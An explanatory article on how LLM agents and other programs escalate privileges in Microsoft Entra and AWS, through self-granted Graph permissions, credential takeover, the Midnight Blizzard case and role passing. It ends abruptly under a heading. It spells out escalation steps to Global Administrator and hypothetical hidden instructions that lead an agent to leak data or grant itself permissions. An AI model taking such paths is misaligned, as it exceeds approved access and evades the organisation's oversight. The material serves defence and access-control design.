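# Privilege escalation by LLM agents that create tools or request new permissions

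## Permissions, consent and the power to grant

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is any function, script or service that the agent can call, such as a mailbox search or a database query. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software called the harness builds the model's context, runs the tool calls the model writes and enforces any limits the developer has set. An agent that "has access" to something usually has a harness or tool that holds a credential for it.

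Privilege escalation occurs when a person or program gains the ability to do something beyond what it was approved to do. An agent can do this without exploiting a software bug, either by receiving more permissions while it works or by writing a tool that has more access than the agent itself. Both routes raise the old access control problem of who may grant permissions and under what conditions.

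### Principals, permissions and consent

Suppose a company wants an agent that draws organisation charts from the job title and manager listed in each employee's profile. To read the profiles, the agent needs a principal, which is an identity that can authenticate and hold permissions. A principal can belong to a person or a program. In Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's cloud identity system, the company has its own separate directory of users, programs and settings, called a tenant, and a program acts inside it through a service principal. The chart agent doesn't need tenant administration, which is power over the directory itself, meaning its identities, roles, credentials and permission grants.

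The agent needs a scope, a named unit of access that a program requests and that its access token then records. Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to data in Microsoft's cloud, builds these names from a resource, an operation and a constraint, so the right to read every user's profile is User.Read.All. The same name can refer to a delegated permission, which a program uses on behalf of a signed-in user, or an application permission, which it holds in its own name with no user present. (Microsoft also calls application permissions app roles, and often uses "scope" only for the delegated kind.) With a delegated permission, the program can do only what both its own permissions and the user's rights allow. If Tom in accounts can see forty profiles, a chart agent with the delegated permission can see only those forty when working on his behalf, while one with the application permission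 can see every profile in the tenant.

A delegated permission can still give an agent broad access if the signed-in user has broad privileges. The broadest delegated permission in Microsoft Graph covers nearly all directory operations, so an agent that holds it while a senior administrator is signed in has few higher privileges left to gain.

Consent is the step in which a user or administrator sees a request for permissions and accepts it. In Microsoft's documented sequence, the user signs in, and Entra checks whether the directory already has a record of consent for the permissions the program wants. If it finds none, and the company lets users decide for themselves, Entra shows a prompt that mainly lists the permissions requested and the publisher's details. When the user accepts, Entra stores the consent and usually doesn't show the prompt again at later sign-ins. An administrator can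 also accept once for the whole organisation. Only two administrator roles can accept Graph's application permissions, so a chart agent that runs overnight with nobody signed in needs an administrator in one of those roles to accept.

Companies can turn off user consent and enable a request procedure instead. The user then sees a notice that approval is required, writes a justification and sends it to designated reviewers, who approve, deny or block the request.

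Consent creates a record, and that record gives the program its access. Anything that can write the record directly can grant the same access without a prompt, and Microsoft Graph has a permission that lets a program do this. Microsoft also notes that the owner of a resource can preauthorise a program so that users never see the prompt, and that directory roles can give access that no consent prompt listed. A program may therefore be able to do more than anyone accepted in a consent prompt.

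### Held and reachable authority

H is the set of permissions an agent holds now. Some permissions let the agent change who holds what, for instance by creating an identity, resetting a credential or assigning a role. R is the set of everything the agent could come to exercise through any finite sequence of calls that the rules allow, either under its own name or through another principal or program that it controls. R always contains H. If A is the set of permissions somebody approved, escalation is whatever is in R but not in A.

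Under this definition, the fault exists as soon as the path does, even if the agent never takes it. This is stricter than counting only the paths that agents have taken, and it suits approval decisions, which are made before anyone knows what the agent will do. A powerful program does not necessarily have the fault. If the approvers of an identity-management service knew that it could assign any role, its R is very large, but its A is just as large.

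Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across a cluster of machines, has a built-in read-only role that shows how far apart H and R can be. The role allows its holder to view most objects, but Secrets are among the exceptions. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains that Secrets contain the credentials of service accounts, the identities that programs use there, so anyone who can read them can act as any service account in that part of the cluster. If the role included Secrets, its nominally read-only access would indirectly allow its holder to do whatever those accounts can do.

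Tools can extend an agent's access in a similar way. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (Special Publication 800-53), from the US standards institute NIST, addresses this risk in control AC-6(8). Under that control, organisations prevent software they select from running at higher privilege levels than the users who run it, because those users may otherwise gain the extra privileges indirectly. If the chart agent can start a script that runs under an identity with more privileges, it can do more even though its own list of permissions hasn't changed.

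The largest gap between H and R comes from grant authority, the power to give permissions to a principal rather than to use them. For example, a tenant might have 300 permissions in all, and the chart agent's request might have included one item it didn't need.

1. The agent holds two permissions. It can read all staff profiles, and it can give any permission to any service principal.
2. It makes a grant that names itself as the recipient and the right to read all mailboxes as the permission. The rules allow this call. The agent now holds three permissions.
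3. It repeats the call for each permission that it still lacks. After 298 grants it holds all 300.

At the start, the agent held two permissions (H = 2) and could reach 300 (R = 300). If it had the right to read all groups instead of the grant authority, it would still hold two permissions but could reach only those two. A consent prompt would show two lines in either case, so the person reading it would have to know which permissions the second line lets the agent reach.

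Tighter limits on an agent's power to grant permissions reduce the number it can reach. If an agent holds two permissions and can grant only ten other named ones, it can reach at most twelve, provided that none of the ten gives it a way to gain more. Checking that condition takes most of the effort, and no procedure can settle every such case for access-control systems in general.

### Attenuation

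One safeguard, called attenuation, lets a principal grant a permission only if it holds that permission itself at the time of the grant, over at least the same range of resources. In the example above, the agent could then grant only the two permissions it has, out of the 300, and granting them to itself would change nothing. If grants are the only way to gain a permission, principals who grant permissions to each other also can't gain one that none of them had at the start, because every grant copies a permission that someone in the group already holds.

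Kubernetes prevents users from granting permissions they don't have. A user can create, change or assign a role only if they already have every permission in it, over the same part of the cluster. For example, a user who cannot list Secrets across the cluster cannot create a role that allows it. The Kubernetes API enforces this rule whichever authorisation method the cluster uses.

There are two exceptions, and both amount to a power to grant permissions. A permission called "escalate" lets its holder write roles that contain permissions he lacks, and one called "bind" lets him assign such roles. In the documentation's example, a user may assign three named roles inside one namespace, a walled-off part of the cluster. The example restricts which roles he can assign and where, but not who can receive them, so he can assign the strongest of the three to himself.

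A system in which everyone obeyed attenuation could never start, because somebody has to make the first grants. According to the Kubernetes documentation, this first user must grant permissions they do not yet have. Kubernetes allows this through a special credential tied to a superuser role.

Attenuation also limits grantors only to the permissions they hold, so an approver who holds nearly every permission in the tenant can grant nearly all of them. Nor does it prevent copying. The chart agent could pass its right to read profiles to a second service principal, which would keep that right after somebody deleted the agent.

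### Separation of duties

Separation of duties requires a second party for sensitive changes. No single principal may both request and approve such a change, or both make and authorise it, regardless of how many permissions the requester or approver holds.

The standard formulation for computer systems comes from David Clark and David Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that businesses care less about secrecy than about records that nobody can falsify, and they took their model from bookkeeping. One person authorises a purchase order, another records that the goods arrived, another records the invoice, and another authorises payment. A false entry at one stage won't match the others unless several people conspire. Their most basic rule was that whoever creates or certifies a procedure for changing the records may not also execute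 it. An agent that writes a tool and then runs it appears to break that rule.

Separation of duties is control AC-5 in NIST's catalogue. It requires an organisation to identify and document which duties of individuals need separating, and to define access authorisations that support the separation. The control is meant to address the abuse of authorised privileges and to reduce the risk of malicious activity without collusion. NIST warns that violations can span several systems. It leaves the list of duties to each organisation but gives a few examples, including that staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions.

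AC-5 is worded for individuals and their roles, whereas AC-6, the control on least privilege, expressly covers processes that act on behalf of users. Applying AC-5 to agents therefore takes some interpretation, chiefly of what counts as a second party. Two service principals controlled by one agent are effectively one party, even though they have separate directory entries. Two agents built on the same model are a harder case, because the same misleading document could lead both to the same wrong decision without their colluding.

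The Entra request procedure separates duties for ordinary users, because one person asks and another decides. An administrator, however, can consent on behalf of the organisation without anyone else's approval. Microsoft calls this a sensitive operation and tells administrators not to grant consent unless they understand who controls the program and why it is requesting the permissions. How well this advice works depends on the individual administrator's judgement.

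### Where the two rules collide

The two safeguards can conflict. Suppose the company appoints a security administrator to decide who may read salary records. Separation of duties suggests that the administrator should manage access to the records but never read them. Under attenuation, however, people can grant only the permissions they hold, so the company would have to give the administrator permission to read the records too.

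In practice, many organisations choose separation and accept that a grantor can hand out more permissions than he holds. The danger is that he will grant them to himself. Joyner, a security administrator at a publishing-services firm, described this problem in a post to a security mailing list. She wrote that security staff would ideally only modify permissions and not have full access to business data, but that they could still grant themselves that access. Her remedy was to audit what administrators do. One practitioner's post is little evidence of how common the arrangement is, but the weakness follows from the definitions. The remedy also explains NIST's example about audit staff, because a log does not deter administrators who can edit it.

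A rule against granting permissions to oneself would prevent the grant that an audit finds only afterwards. Such a rule may be enough for a person with one account, but it is much weaker for software. A chart agent that can create service principals can grant the permission to a new principal and act through it without breaking the rule. The rule therefore has to cover every principal that the grantor controls, and identifying those principals is itself a question about reachable authority.

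### Confused deputies

An agent can do harm without gaining a new permission. The classic example is the confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The operators had given the compiler a licence to write files in a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's rights, with no way to specify which it was using for a given write. The code was correct until somebody added the licence. He proposed capabilities, references that both identify a resource and carry the right to use it.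 The user could not have supplied a valid one for the billing file, so the compiler would not have overwritten it. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) later gave a formal account of what it means for a program to be free of this problem.

SC Media's *How the ‘Confused Deputy Problem’ has made a comeback*, a column by an adviser to a security vendor, directly compares agents to confused deputies. If an instruction hidden in a staff profile led the chart agent to send every profile to an outsider, the agent would be a confused deputy, and it would have used only the permission the company gave it. The permission records would be identical before and after, and the usual defence would apply, which is to give the agent less access in the first place.

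Acquisition is a different failure, in which the directory ends up containing a grant that nobody approved, or the agent becomes able to run a program that has more access than the agent had before. Giving the agent fewer permissions at the start does not help if those permissions include a way to get more. Either failure can lead to the other. A confused deputy with grant authority is the worst case of both, because the same hidden instruction that would have caused the company to lose its staff profiles could make the agent grant permissions to itself or someone else.

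## Microsoft Graph: a permission that grants other permissions

Microsoft Graph's AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All permission is like the one in the earlier example, where an agent went from two permissions to 300. A program that holds it as an application permission can give any application permission to any service principal in the tenant, including its own. Elkabas and Nahum, writing for the identity-security company Semperis, counted 576 permissions in Graph alone. The program can also use this permission to gain the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in an Entra tenant.

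### Two ways to get an application permission

Permissions are usually granted through a consent screen, which an administrator must accept before the overnight chart agent can read staff profiles. Microsoft's *Grant tenant-wide admin consent to applications* warns that accepting gives both the program and its publisher access to the organisation's data, and tells administrators to review the requested permissions carefully first. A Privileged Role Administrator can accept any permission for any programming interface (API). Application Administrators, Cloud Application Administrators and AI Administrators can accept any permission except Graph's application permissions, according to Microsoft's consent guide.

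The other way to grant a permission is through Graph, without a consent screen. Entra stores each grant as an object in the directory, and Graph lets an authorised caller create, change or delete that object like any other data. To give the chart agent its permission, the caller sends identifiers for the program that will receive the permission, the API that offers it, and the permission itself. Microsoft recommends this method for automation and bulk changes because it avoids interactive consent, but cautions in the same guide that permissions granted this way "aren't subject to review or confirmation and take effect immediately".

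The chart agent gets the same access through the consent screen or a direct write. The consent screen shows an administrator the agent's name and requested permissions when they decide. For a direct write, Entra checks only that the caller is allowed to write grants. Someone approved the caller for that earlier, perhaps years ago and before the chart agent existed.

AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All also has a delegated form, which is less dangerous because it is limited by the signed-in user's own rights. Microsoft tells anyone creating these grants from a command line to sign in as a Privileged Role Administrator, who could already accept the same permissions on the consent screen.

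### From one permission to Global Administrator

Entra has two parallel systems of authority. API permissions, such as User.Read.All, determine what a program can do through a particular API. Directory roles, such as Global Administrator, give power over the directory itself, and both people and programs can hold them. Andy Robbins, a researcher at the security firm SpecterOps, showed in *Azure Privilege Escalation via Azure API Permissions Abuse* (2021) that a program can use certain API permissions to gain a directory role.

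1. The program signs in as its service principal, which holds AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All. Nobody has to be present. Multifactor authentication, which would ask a person for a second proof of identity, doesn't apply to a program that signs in with a secret or certificate.
2. It writes a grant that names itself as the recipient and RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory as the permission. That second permission lets a program decide who holds which directory role. Entra checks that the caller may write grants. No consent screen appears and no second person approves. Attenuation is missing too, since the program doesn't have to hold the permission it hands out.
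3. It signs in again. An access token is a snapshot of the permissions a program had when Entra issued it, so the new permission appears only in a new token. This causes a short delay, but Entra issues the new token without asking anyone.
4. It assigns the Global Administrator role to itself or to a user account. Entra checks for the role-management permission, which the program now has. It doesn't require the program to hold the role already, and no other administrator has to confirm the assignment.

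The agent in the earlier example needed 298 grants to reach everything, but in Entra it needs only one grant and one role assignment, because the role includes the other permissions. The role also takes effect almost immediately because, according to Elkabas and Nahum, most Microsoft services look up a caller's directory roles at each request instead of relying on the token.

Elkabas and Nahum followed the same steps in EntraGoat, a simulated tenant that Semperis built for practising attacks. They started with a leaked certificate belonging to a finance-reporting program. The tenant had certificate sign-in switched off, but that setting applies only to people, so the certificate still worked. Once the program was a Global Administrator, they used it to reset a human administrator's password and signed in as that person.

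Microsoft cautions in its permissions reference that both AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All and RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory let a program grant additional privileges to itself, to other programs or to any user. In the documentation for BloodHound, its tool for mapping attack paths, SpecterOps still lists the ability to grant application permissions as a route to tenant compromise. Installing updates won't close this route, because it consists of permitted calls.

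### The delegated counterpart

A separate permission, DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All, lets a program write grants of delegated permissions. Each grant specifies a program, an API, a list of scopes, and whether it applies to one user or everyone in the tenant. Microsoft again warns that nobody reviews these grants and that they take effect immediately.

Suppose the chart agent holds this permission and writes a grant that lets it read mail on behalf of every employee. It can't read any mail yet, because a delegated permission needs a signed-in user. When Tom in accounts signs in to look at an organisation chart, Entra finds an existing consent record for every permission the agent requests, so it doesn't prompt him, and the agent can now read his mail. It can't read anyone else's until they sign in too. If a senior administrator signs in, and the grant also lists the delegated form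 of RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory, the agent can assign directory roles using her authority.

How much access this permission can give depends on who uses the program, which may be why it gets less attention. Microsoft's permissions reference includes a caution for AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All but not for this permission. Microsoft's command-line guide, however, warns that a holder of either permission can "elevate privileges for any app, user, or group". The guide also shows how to add scopes to an existing grant. A program that employees have used for months could gain access this way without a new grant appearing in the directory, so an auditor who only counts grants would miss the change.

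### People and programs that can take over

Anyone who can sign in as a service principal can use its permissions. Signing in requires a credential, and Entra lets several kinds of principal add a credential to an application that someone else set up.

Robbins demonstrated the consequence in a test tenant. A user there owned a program that held AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All, and this ownership was his only route to Global Administrator, the tenant's highest role. When he tried to give himself the role directly, Entra blocked him. He then added a password to the program, signed in as the program, granted it the role-management permission, and used that permission to make his own account a Global Administrator.

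Owners can do this. Robbins also listed holders of the Application Administrator, Cloud Application Administrator and Hybrid Identity Administrator roles, and any program with the permission Application.ReadWrite.All. Looking only at current role-holders would miss people who can activate a role through Microsoft's system for temporary roles, and people who have a role through a security group.

This undermines the rule that Application Administrators are not allowed to accept Graph's application permissions on the consent screen. If any program in the tenant already holds AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All, an Application Administrator can add a credential to it, sign in as it and create any grants they like.

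Application.ReadWrite.All creates the same problem for software. Microsoft says it lets a program create, read, update and delete applications and service principals, and that it "does not allow management of consent grants". That is true of the calls the permission directly allows, but Microsoft warns in the same entry that permissions for managing credentials let a program act as other entities and use their privileges.

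Suppose the chart agent's developer had asked for Application.ReadWrite.All so that the agent could keep the company's list of programs up to date. The tenant also has a provisioning service, which holds AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All to set up other programs. The agent could add a credential to the provisioning service, sign in as that service and gain all of its access. The consent screen would not have shown this to the administrator who approved the agent. If the company installed the provisioning service a year after the approval, the agent's reachable authority would grow from almost nothing to the whole tenant without any change to the agent.

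### A feature or a flaw

Robbins didn't think Microsoft had made a mistake. Organisations use these permissions for automated processes, he argued, so the ability to skip the consent screen is "a crucial feature that enables full automation of privileged actions". In an earlier post about a different escalation path, he had suggested a fix based on Entra's existing rule that stops most administrators from resetting a Global Administrator's password, but he saw no similar fix here.

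Elkabas and Nahum went further. They had described the permission as a bypass, but added in a note that it doesn't bypass admin consent because "it *is* admin consent". An administrator has to accept the permission before the program can consent on behalf of others. On this view, a program that made itself Global Administrator would have done nothing beyond what somebody had approved.

Whether that is right in a given tenant depends on what the administrator understood. The permission's display text, "Manage app permission grants and app role assignments", doesn't mention the Global Administrator role. An administrator who had read Microsoft's caution would know what he was accepting, but one who had read only the display text might think he was approving a clerical tool. Even a fully informed administrator was approving the permission for a particular program doing a particular job. His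 approval didn't extend to an owner who adds his own credential two years later, so that route is escalation under any interpretation.

Robbins shows that some programs need to grant permissions with nobody watching, but not that they need to grant every permission or grant permissions to themselves. The two safeguards from the previous section help to distinguish these cases.

Under attenuation, the provisioning service could grant only the permissions it held. To set up fifty programs that between them read profiles, mailboxes and files, it would need permission to read all of those itself. It could still run unattended, but it could no longer make itself Global Administrator unless somebody had given it a permission that leads to that role. However, the service would always have access to a great deal of data it doesn't need. This drawback may be smaller than it looks, because a thief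 who steals the service's credential today needs one more call to get at that data. An organisation that wanted to keep its provisioning service away from salary records would still be right to object.

Separation of duties is more compatible with automation than Robbins's argument might suggest, because the second party doesn't have to be a person. One program could propose a grant, and another with different owners and credentials could check the proposal against a fixed list and write the grant. Both could run overnight. Separation of duties would exclude only the present arrangement, in which one program decides on a grant, writes it and can name itself as the recipient.

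In *Is it possible to limit AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All ?*, a post on Microsoft's question forum, Arp (2021) asked whether he could restrict the permission to particular groups, service principals or resources. He wanted to automate the creation of applications without leaving "a giant security hole" if somebody leaked the automation's credentials.

Entra does have a limit of this kind, but it applies to directory roles. According to Microsoft's documentation on custom roles, an organisation can create a role whose holders may consent for the whole tenant only within a named policy, such as one for low-risk applications. Microsoft also says that a built-in policy already sets the conditions under which Application Administrators may consent. Amazon's cloud can similarly restrict the passing of roles to programs. Such a limit lets automation go ahead, and an administrator can read what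 is approved.

The limited role has two weak points. First, its policy must leave out every permission that leads to more permissions, including those that manage credentials. Second, the Graph permission Policy.ReadWrite.PermissionGrant lets a program edit the policies, so a program with both that permission and the limited role might be able to loosen its own limit. Arp also doubted that a policy would help once a program held AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All, so the limited role makes sense only as a replacement for that permission.

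Robbins was right that unattended granting is a legitimate function. The permission that provides it is much broader than the function requires.

### What a permission's name reveals

A reviewer ranking Graph permissions by how powerful they sound would probably put Directory.ReadWrite.All near the top. In its permissions reference, Microsoft describes the access this permission gives as "broadly equivalent to a global tenant admin" and says programs with it can manage authorisation for other programs and users.

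In *Directory.ReadWrite.All Is Not As Powerful As You Might Think*, Robbins (2024) tested that claim. In one test, he gave five service principals different combinations of permissions and had each try to add an owner to a sixth. Ownership matters because an owner can add credentials. The service principal with both Directory.ReadWrite.All and Application.ReadWrite.All succeeded. The one with only Directory.ReadWrite.All got an insufficient privileges error in both the standard and beta versions of Graph.

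Robbins ran similar tests on the other calls he thought an intruder would want. With only Directory.ReadWrite.All, a program couldn't make itself Global Administrator, grant itself an application permission, reset anyone's password, or add credentials or owners to other programs. It could create users and could add members and owners to groups that are not eligible for directory roles. He judged this closer to the role of Groups Administrator.

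Microsoft's entry partly supports him. According to its description, the delegated form of the permission does not allow deleting users or groups or resetting passwords, all of which a Global Administrator can do.

Robbins tested only the calls he knew about. He said he could be wrong, and he expected changes in Graph to make his results out of date. He also thought the permission could still be dangerous, because groups without directory roles can hold roles in Azure, Microsoft's platform for servers and storage, and he had seen attack paths run through such groups to Global Administrator. Microsoft hasn't withdrawn its statement. Robbins's tests are better evidence about particular calls than a general sentence in a reference, but they date from February 2024, and an organisation that depends on the answer should repeat them in its own tenant.

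His practical worry was that reviewers would spend their time on this permission and overlook RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory and AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All, the two that he said guarantee escalation to Global Administrator. The display texts give them little help. ("RBAC" in the table stands for role-based access control.)

| Application permission | Microsoft's display text | What a program holding only this permission can reach |
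|---|---|---|
| AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All | Manage app permission grants and app role assignments | Any application permission, then any directory role |
| RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory | Read and write all directory RBAC settings | Any directory role, including Global Administrator |
| Application.ReadWrite.All | Read and write all applications | Whatever the tenant's other programs can reach |
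| Directory.ReadWrite.All | Read and write directory data | New users and ordinary groups, in Robbins's tests, and whatever Azure access those groups carry |

### The Midnight Blizzard intrusion

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that intruders had used a program to grant permissions inside its own corporate tenant. Its security team had detected the attack on 12 January and attributed it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. No LLM agent was involved, but the case is relevant because, in the decisive step, one program granted permissions to others.

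Microsoft gave this account of the attack. The group guessed the password of an account without multifactor authentication in an old test tenant. It tried common passwords on a small number of accounts, with few attempts on each, to avoid triggering a lockout. From there, it found and compromised an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. It created more applications, and a new user account to consent to them in the corporate environment. It then used the old test application to grant the new applications full_access_as_app, a permission in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, that allows access to mailboxes. The group used the new applications to target corporate email accounts.

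Microsoft did not say which permission or role the old application held, or how the group had compromised it. In *Microsoft Breach*, Robbins (2024) tried to infer both. He took "compromise" to mean that the intruders had added a credential to the application's registration, the definition that its developer keeps in one tenant. Other tenants that use the application each have a service principal for it, and a credential on the registration works for all of them. On this reading, the test tenant held the registration and the corporate tenant held a powerful service principal, so a guessed password in the test tenant could lead to access in the corporate tenant.

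Robbins inferred the missing permission from the grants that the application later made. By his account, a service principal can make such grants only if it holds AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All, holds one of three highly privileged directory roles, or holds RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory and uses it to give itself one of those roles. He thought AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All was the most likely. Each of these leads to Global Administrator, so he concluded that the intruders had "complete, unmitigated control" of the corporate tenant as well as access to its mail.

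That conclusion would hold whichever item on the list was correct, but only if the list is complete. Microsoft's consent rules for people are looser. An Application Administrator may consent to permissions for any API except Microsoft Graph, and full_access_as_app belongs to Exchange Online, so that role might have been enough to grant it. Robbins ruled this out because, he said, a service principal can't use the consent route and has to write the grant directly, which has stricter requirements. If he was wrong, the old application may have had less power than he thought. His claim is also about what the intruders could have done. Microsoft's account describes them collecting email and doesn't report that they took over the directory.

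Robbins's reading also explains why the intruders created a user account. An ordinary user can consent to an application that asks only for minor permissions, and that consent creates a service principal for it in the user's tenant. The intruders needed those service principals to receive the mailbox permission. If Robbins is right, the consent covered only minor permissions, and the intruders added the mailbox permission afterwards by a direct write.

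An LLM agent running under the old application's identity could have created the same grants, because Graph checks the caller's permissions and the agent would have had the application's.

### Current remedies

The most effective remedy is to let a program hold AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All or RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory only if it needs to. Robbins advised administrators to find every program that holds either permission and ask whether the program needs it, or whether a delegated or weaker permission would do. Microsoft blocks these permissions for programs registered under its newer identity system for agents, but many agents run under ordinary service principals, where the review still matters.

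After the Midnight Blizzard disclosure, Robbins recommended checking foreign applications first. These are registered in someone else's tenant, where the organisation using them can't control who adds credentials. Some are legitimate, and he named products from Okta and Quest as examples. Microsoft's web portal listed the applications with Graph permissions but didn't show which permissions they had or which tenant they came from, so he described how to get those details from the browser's developer tools or with SpecterOps's free scripts.

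Microsoft similarly advised customers to audit the privileges of all their identities, especially those that nobody recognises or uses any more. For programs that need to read mail, it recommended Exchange Online's access controls, which can restrict a program to specific mailboxes.

An organisation that needs to grant permissions unattended can try the custom role with a consent policy. According to Microsoft, the role requires a paid Entra licence, and administrators have to create it from a command line because the web interface doesn't yet support the role's permissions.

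If a program has to keep one of the powerful permissions, everyone who can add a credential to it is in effect a Global Administrator, and the organisation should choose them accordingly. It should remove owners who don't currently need to be owners and reduce the number of people with the application administrator roles. Programs with Application.ReadWrite.All need the same scrutiny. Many could probably use Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy instead, which Microsoft says allows the same operations, but only on applications and service principals that the calling program owns. The chart agent could then still list every program in the tenant, but it couldn't add a credential to the provisioning service unless it owned that service.

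Alerts catch what these measures miss. Entra's audit log records every grant by default. SpecterOps notes that the entry, called "Add app role assignment to service principal", shows who made the change, which program received the permission and which permission it was. *App Granted Privileged Delegated Or App Permissions* (Bercik and Morowczynski, 2022) is a detection rule that raises a high-severity alert for every such entry. The only false alarms it lists are those where a program legitimately needs the permission, but these could be most of the alerts in a company that sets up new programs every day.

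A narrower rule, Splunk's *Detection*, looks only for Application.ReadWrite.All and the two permissions in Robbins's escalation path. But it searches the log for "Update application" operations, and a program can write a grant directly to its own service principal without updating its registration. The rule might therefore miss the most important case. A security team can test this by making a harmless grant through Graph and checking for an alert. Elkabas and Nahum also recommend tracking new credentials on service principals, which could give a warning before the first grant.

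A grant takes effect immediately and all of these alerts arrive afterwards, so a script or an agent could get from the first grant to Global Administrator before anybody had read one. Deleting the grant then isn't enough. Microsoft notes that, for delegated grants, access tokens already issued stay valid until they expire. Removing an application permission also doesn't remove a directory role that the program assigned while it had that permission. Robbins put prevention first because an intruder who has been Global Administrator can leave many other ways back in, and he warned that defenders may never be sure they have found them all.

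## AWS: creating roles and functions under a fixed limit

The Graph permission that lets a program grant other permissions has no upper limit, but Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform, lets an administrator set one. The administrator decides in advance the most that new identities and functions can do, and a program can then create them without anyone reviewing each one.

### Passing a role to a function

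AWS controls access through Identity and Access Management (IAM). Programs on AWS usually act through a role, an identity that has permissions but doesn't belong to any one person. A role's permissions policy lists what the role may do, and its trust policy lists who may use it. A role in an AWS account, which holds one customer's resources and identities, serves much the same purpose as a service principal in an Entra tenant.

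AWS Lambda runs pieces of code called functions. Whoever creates a function supplies the code and names a role. When the function runs, it gets temporary credentials for that role, so it acts with the role's permissions rather than its creator's. An agent that creates a function can therefore make a tool that has permissions the agent itself lacks.

The permission iam:PassRole controls which roles a user can attach to a function or other service. AWS gives the example of Alice, who isn't allowed to use S3, Amazon's file storage. If she can pass a role with S3 access to a service, the service can use S3 on her behalf. When she creates a Lambda function, Lambda checks that she has iam:PassRole for the role she named and refuses if she doesn't. If she does and can also run the function, her code can do anything the role allows, so she can indirectly use the permissions of every role she can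 pass.

In an older blog post, AWS advised administrators to let such a user pass only roles that grant no more than the user already has. This is attenuation, but IAM, unlike Kubernetes, doesn't enforce it. AWS checks only whether the creator may pass that particular role. An administrator can specify the permitted roles individually or by name prefix, and can restrict which services may receive them. In most cases, AWS recommends against letting a user pass any role, because this could allow unintended escalation.

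AWS checks whether someone may pass a role to a service only when they pass it, which for most services happens once, during setup. Someone who can rewrite an existing function's code can therefore use its role without passing one. Passing a role also creates no separate log entry, so an investigator has to check the entry for the function's creation to see which role it received.

### Permissions boundaries

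Restricting iam:PassRole to a list of role names works well when an administrator has already written all the roles. But a program that sets up new applications may need roles that don't exist yet. If it can create roles and write their policies, the list is little help, because the program can put any permission into a role with a permitted name.

A permissions boundary is a policy that an administrator attaches to a role or user to set the maximum permissions that identity can have. It grants no permissions by itself. According to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, in the basic case the identity can perform only the actions that both its own policy and its boundary allow.

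Suppose a company uses an agent to deploy small functions. The agent can create roles, write their policies, pass the roles to Lambda, and create and run functions. It can't read any company data. Someone asks it for a function that draws organisation charts, and a misleading line in the request leads it to write a policy with four permissions: read staff profiles, write chart files, read salary records and create users.

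Without a boundary, the agent goes ahead as follows.

1. It creates a role and attaches the policy with four permissions.
2. It creates a function and passes the role to it. Lambda checks that the agent may pass this role, which it may.
3. It runs the function, whose code can now read salaries and create users. The agent could do neither under its own identity.

The agent could as easily have written a policy that allowed everything, so its reachable authority is the whole account.

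With a boundary, the security team does some work first.

1. It writes a policy called ChartBoundary with three permissions: read staff profiles, write chart files and send notifications.
2. It lets the agent create a role only if the request attaches ChartBoundary. It puts the same condition on changing a role's policies, so that the agent can't add permissions to an older role that has no boundary.
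3. It denies the agent the ability to remove the boundary, replace it with a looser one or edit ChartBoundary itself.
4. It lets the agent pass only roles that carry the boundary, for instance by reserving the start of a name for them.

AWS now creates the role only if the agent includes the boundary. The role has the same four-permission policy as before, but the function can use only two of those permissions.

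| Permission | In the role's policy | In ChartBoundary | Function without the boundary | Function with the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read staff profiles | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write chart files | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read salary records | Yes | No | Allowed | Refused |
| Create users | Yes | No | Allowed | Refused |
| Send notifications | No | Yes | Refused | Refused |

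However many functions the agent creates this way, it can reach only the permissions in D ∪ B, where D is the set it holds itself and B is the set in the boundary. This holds only if neither set includes another way to gain permissions, such as permission to rewrite the code of a function that runs under a stronger role.

AWS's own worked example shows how easy it is to leave a way around a boundary. María, an administrator, lets her colleague Zhang create users under a boundary. So that he can help people who are locked out, she also lets him reset passwords and create access keys for every user except those on a list of exceptions, which contains only María. If the company had a second administrator with a user account, Zhang could reset her password and sign in as her, and no boundary on the users he creates would prevent this.

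### Exceptions for resource-based policies

The intersection rule covers policies attached to identities. AWS customers can also attach a policy to a resource, such as a storage bucket or a stored password, to specify who may use it. Within one account, some of these resource-based policies can give an identity access that its boundary does not allow.

If a resource-based policy names a role, the role still can't do anything its permissions boundary omits. If the policy names a user, a role session (one period of use of a role) or a federated user session (a temporary session created from a user's credentials), it grants access even when the boundary omits that permission. An explicit denial overrides grants in every type of policy.

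In the same example, Zhang creates a user called Nikhil, whose boundary explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs and doesn't mention Secrets Manager, the AWS service that stores passwords and keys. Nikhil can't write to the bucket even if somebody adds a policy to it that allows him to, but he can read a secret if somebody adds a policy to that secret allowing it.

This matters for agents because a program using a role acts through a role session. If the deployment agent could edit the policy on the salary records, it could name one of its function's sessions there and bypass ChartBoundary. The security team should treat permission to edit resource policies as a form of grant authority, and withhold it or restrict it to harmless resources. The boundary should also explicitly deny access to the salary records. AWS also offers service control policies, which set limits that apply to every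 request by any principal in an account.

### What the limit leaves to the creator

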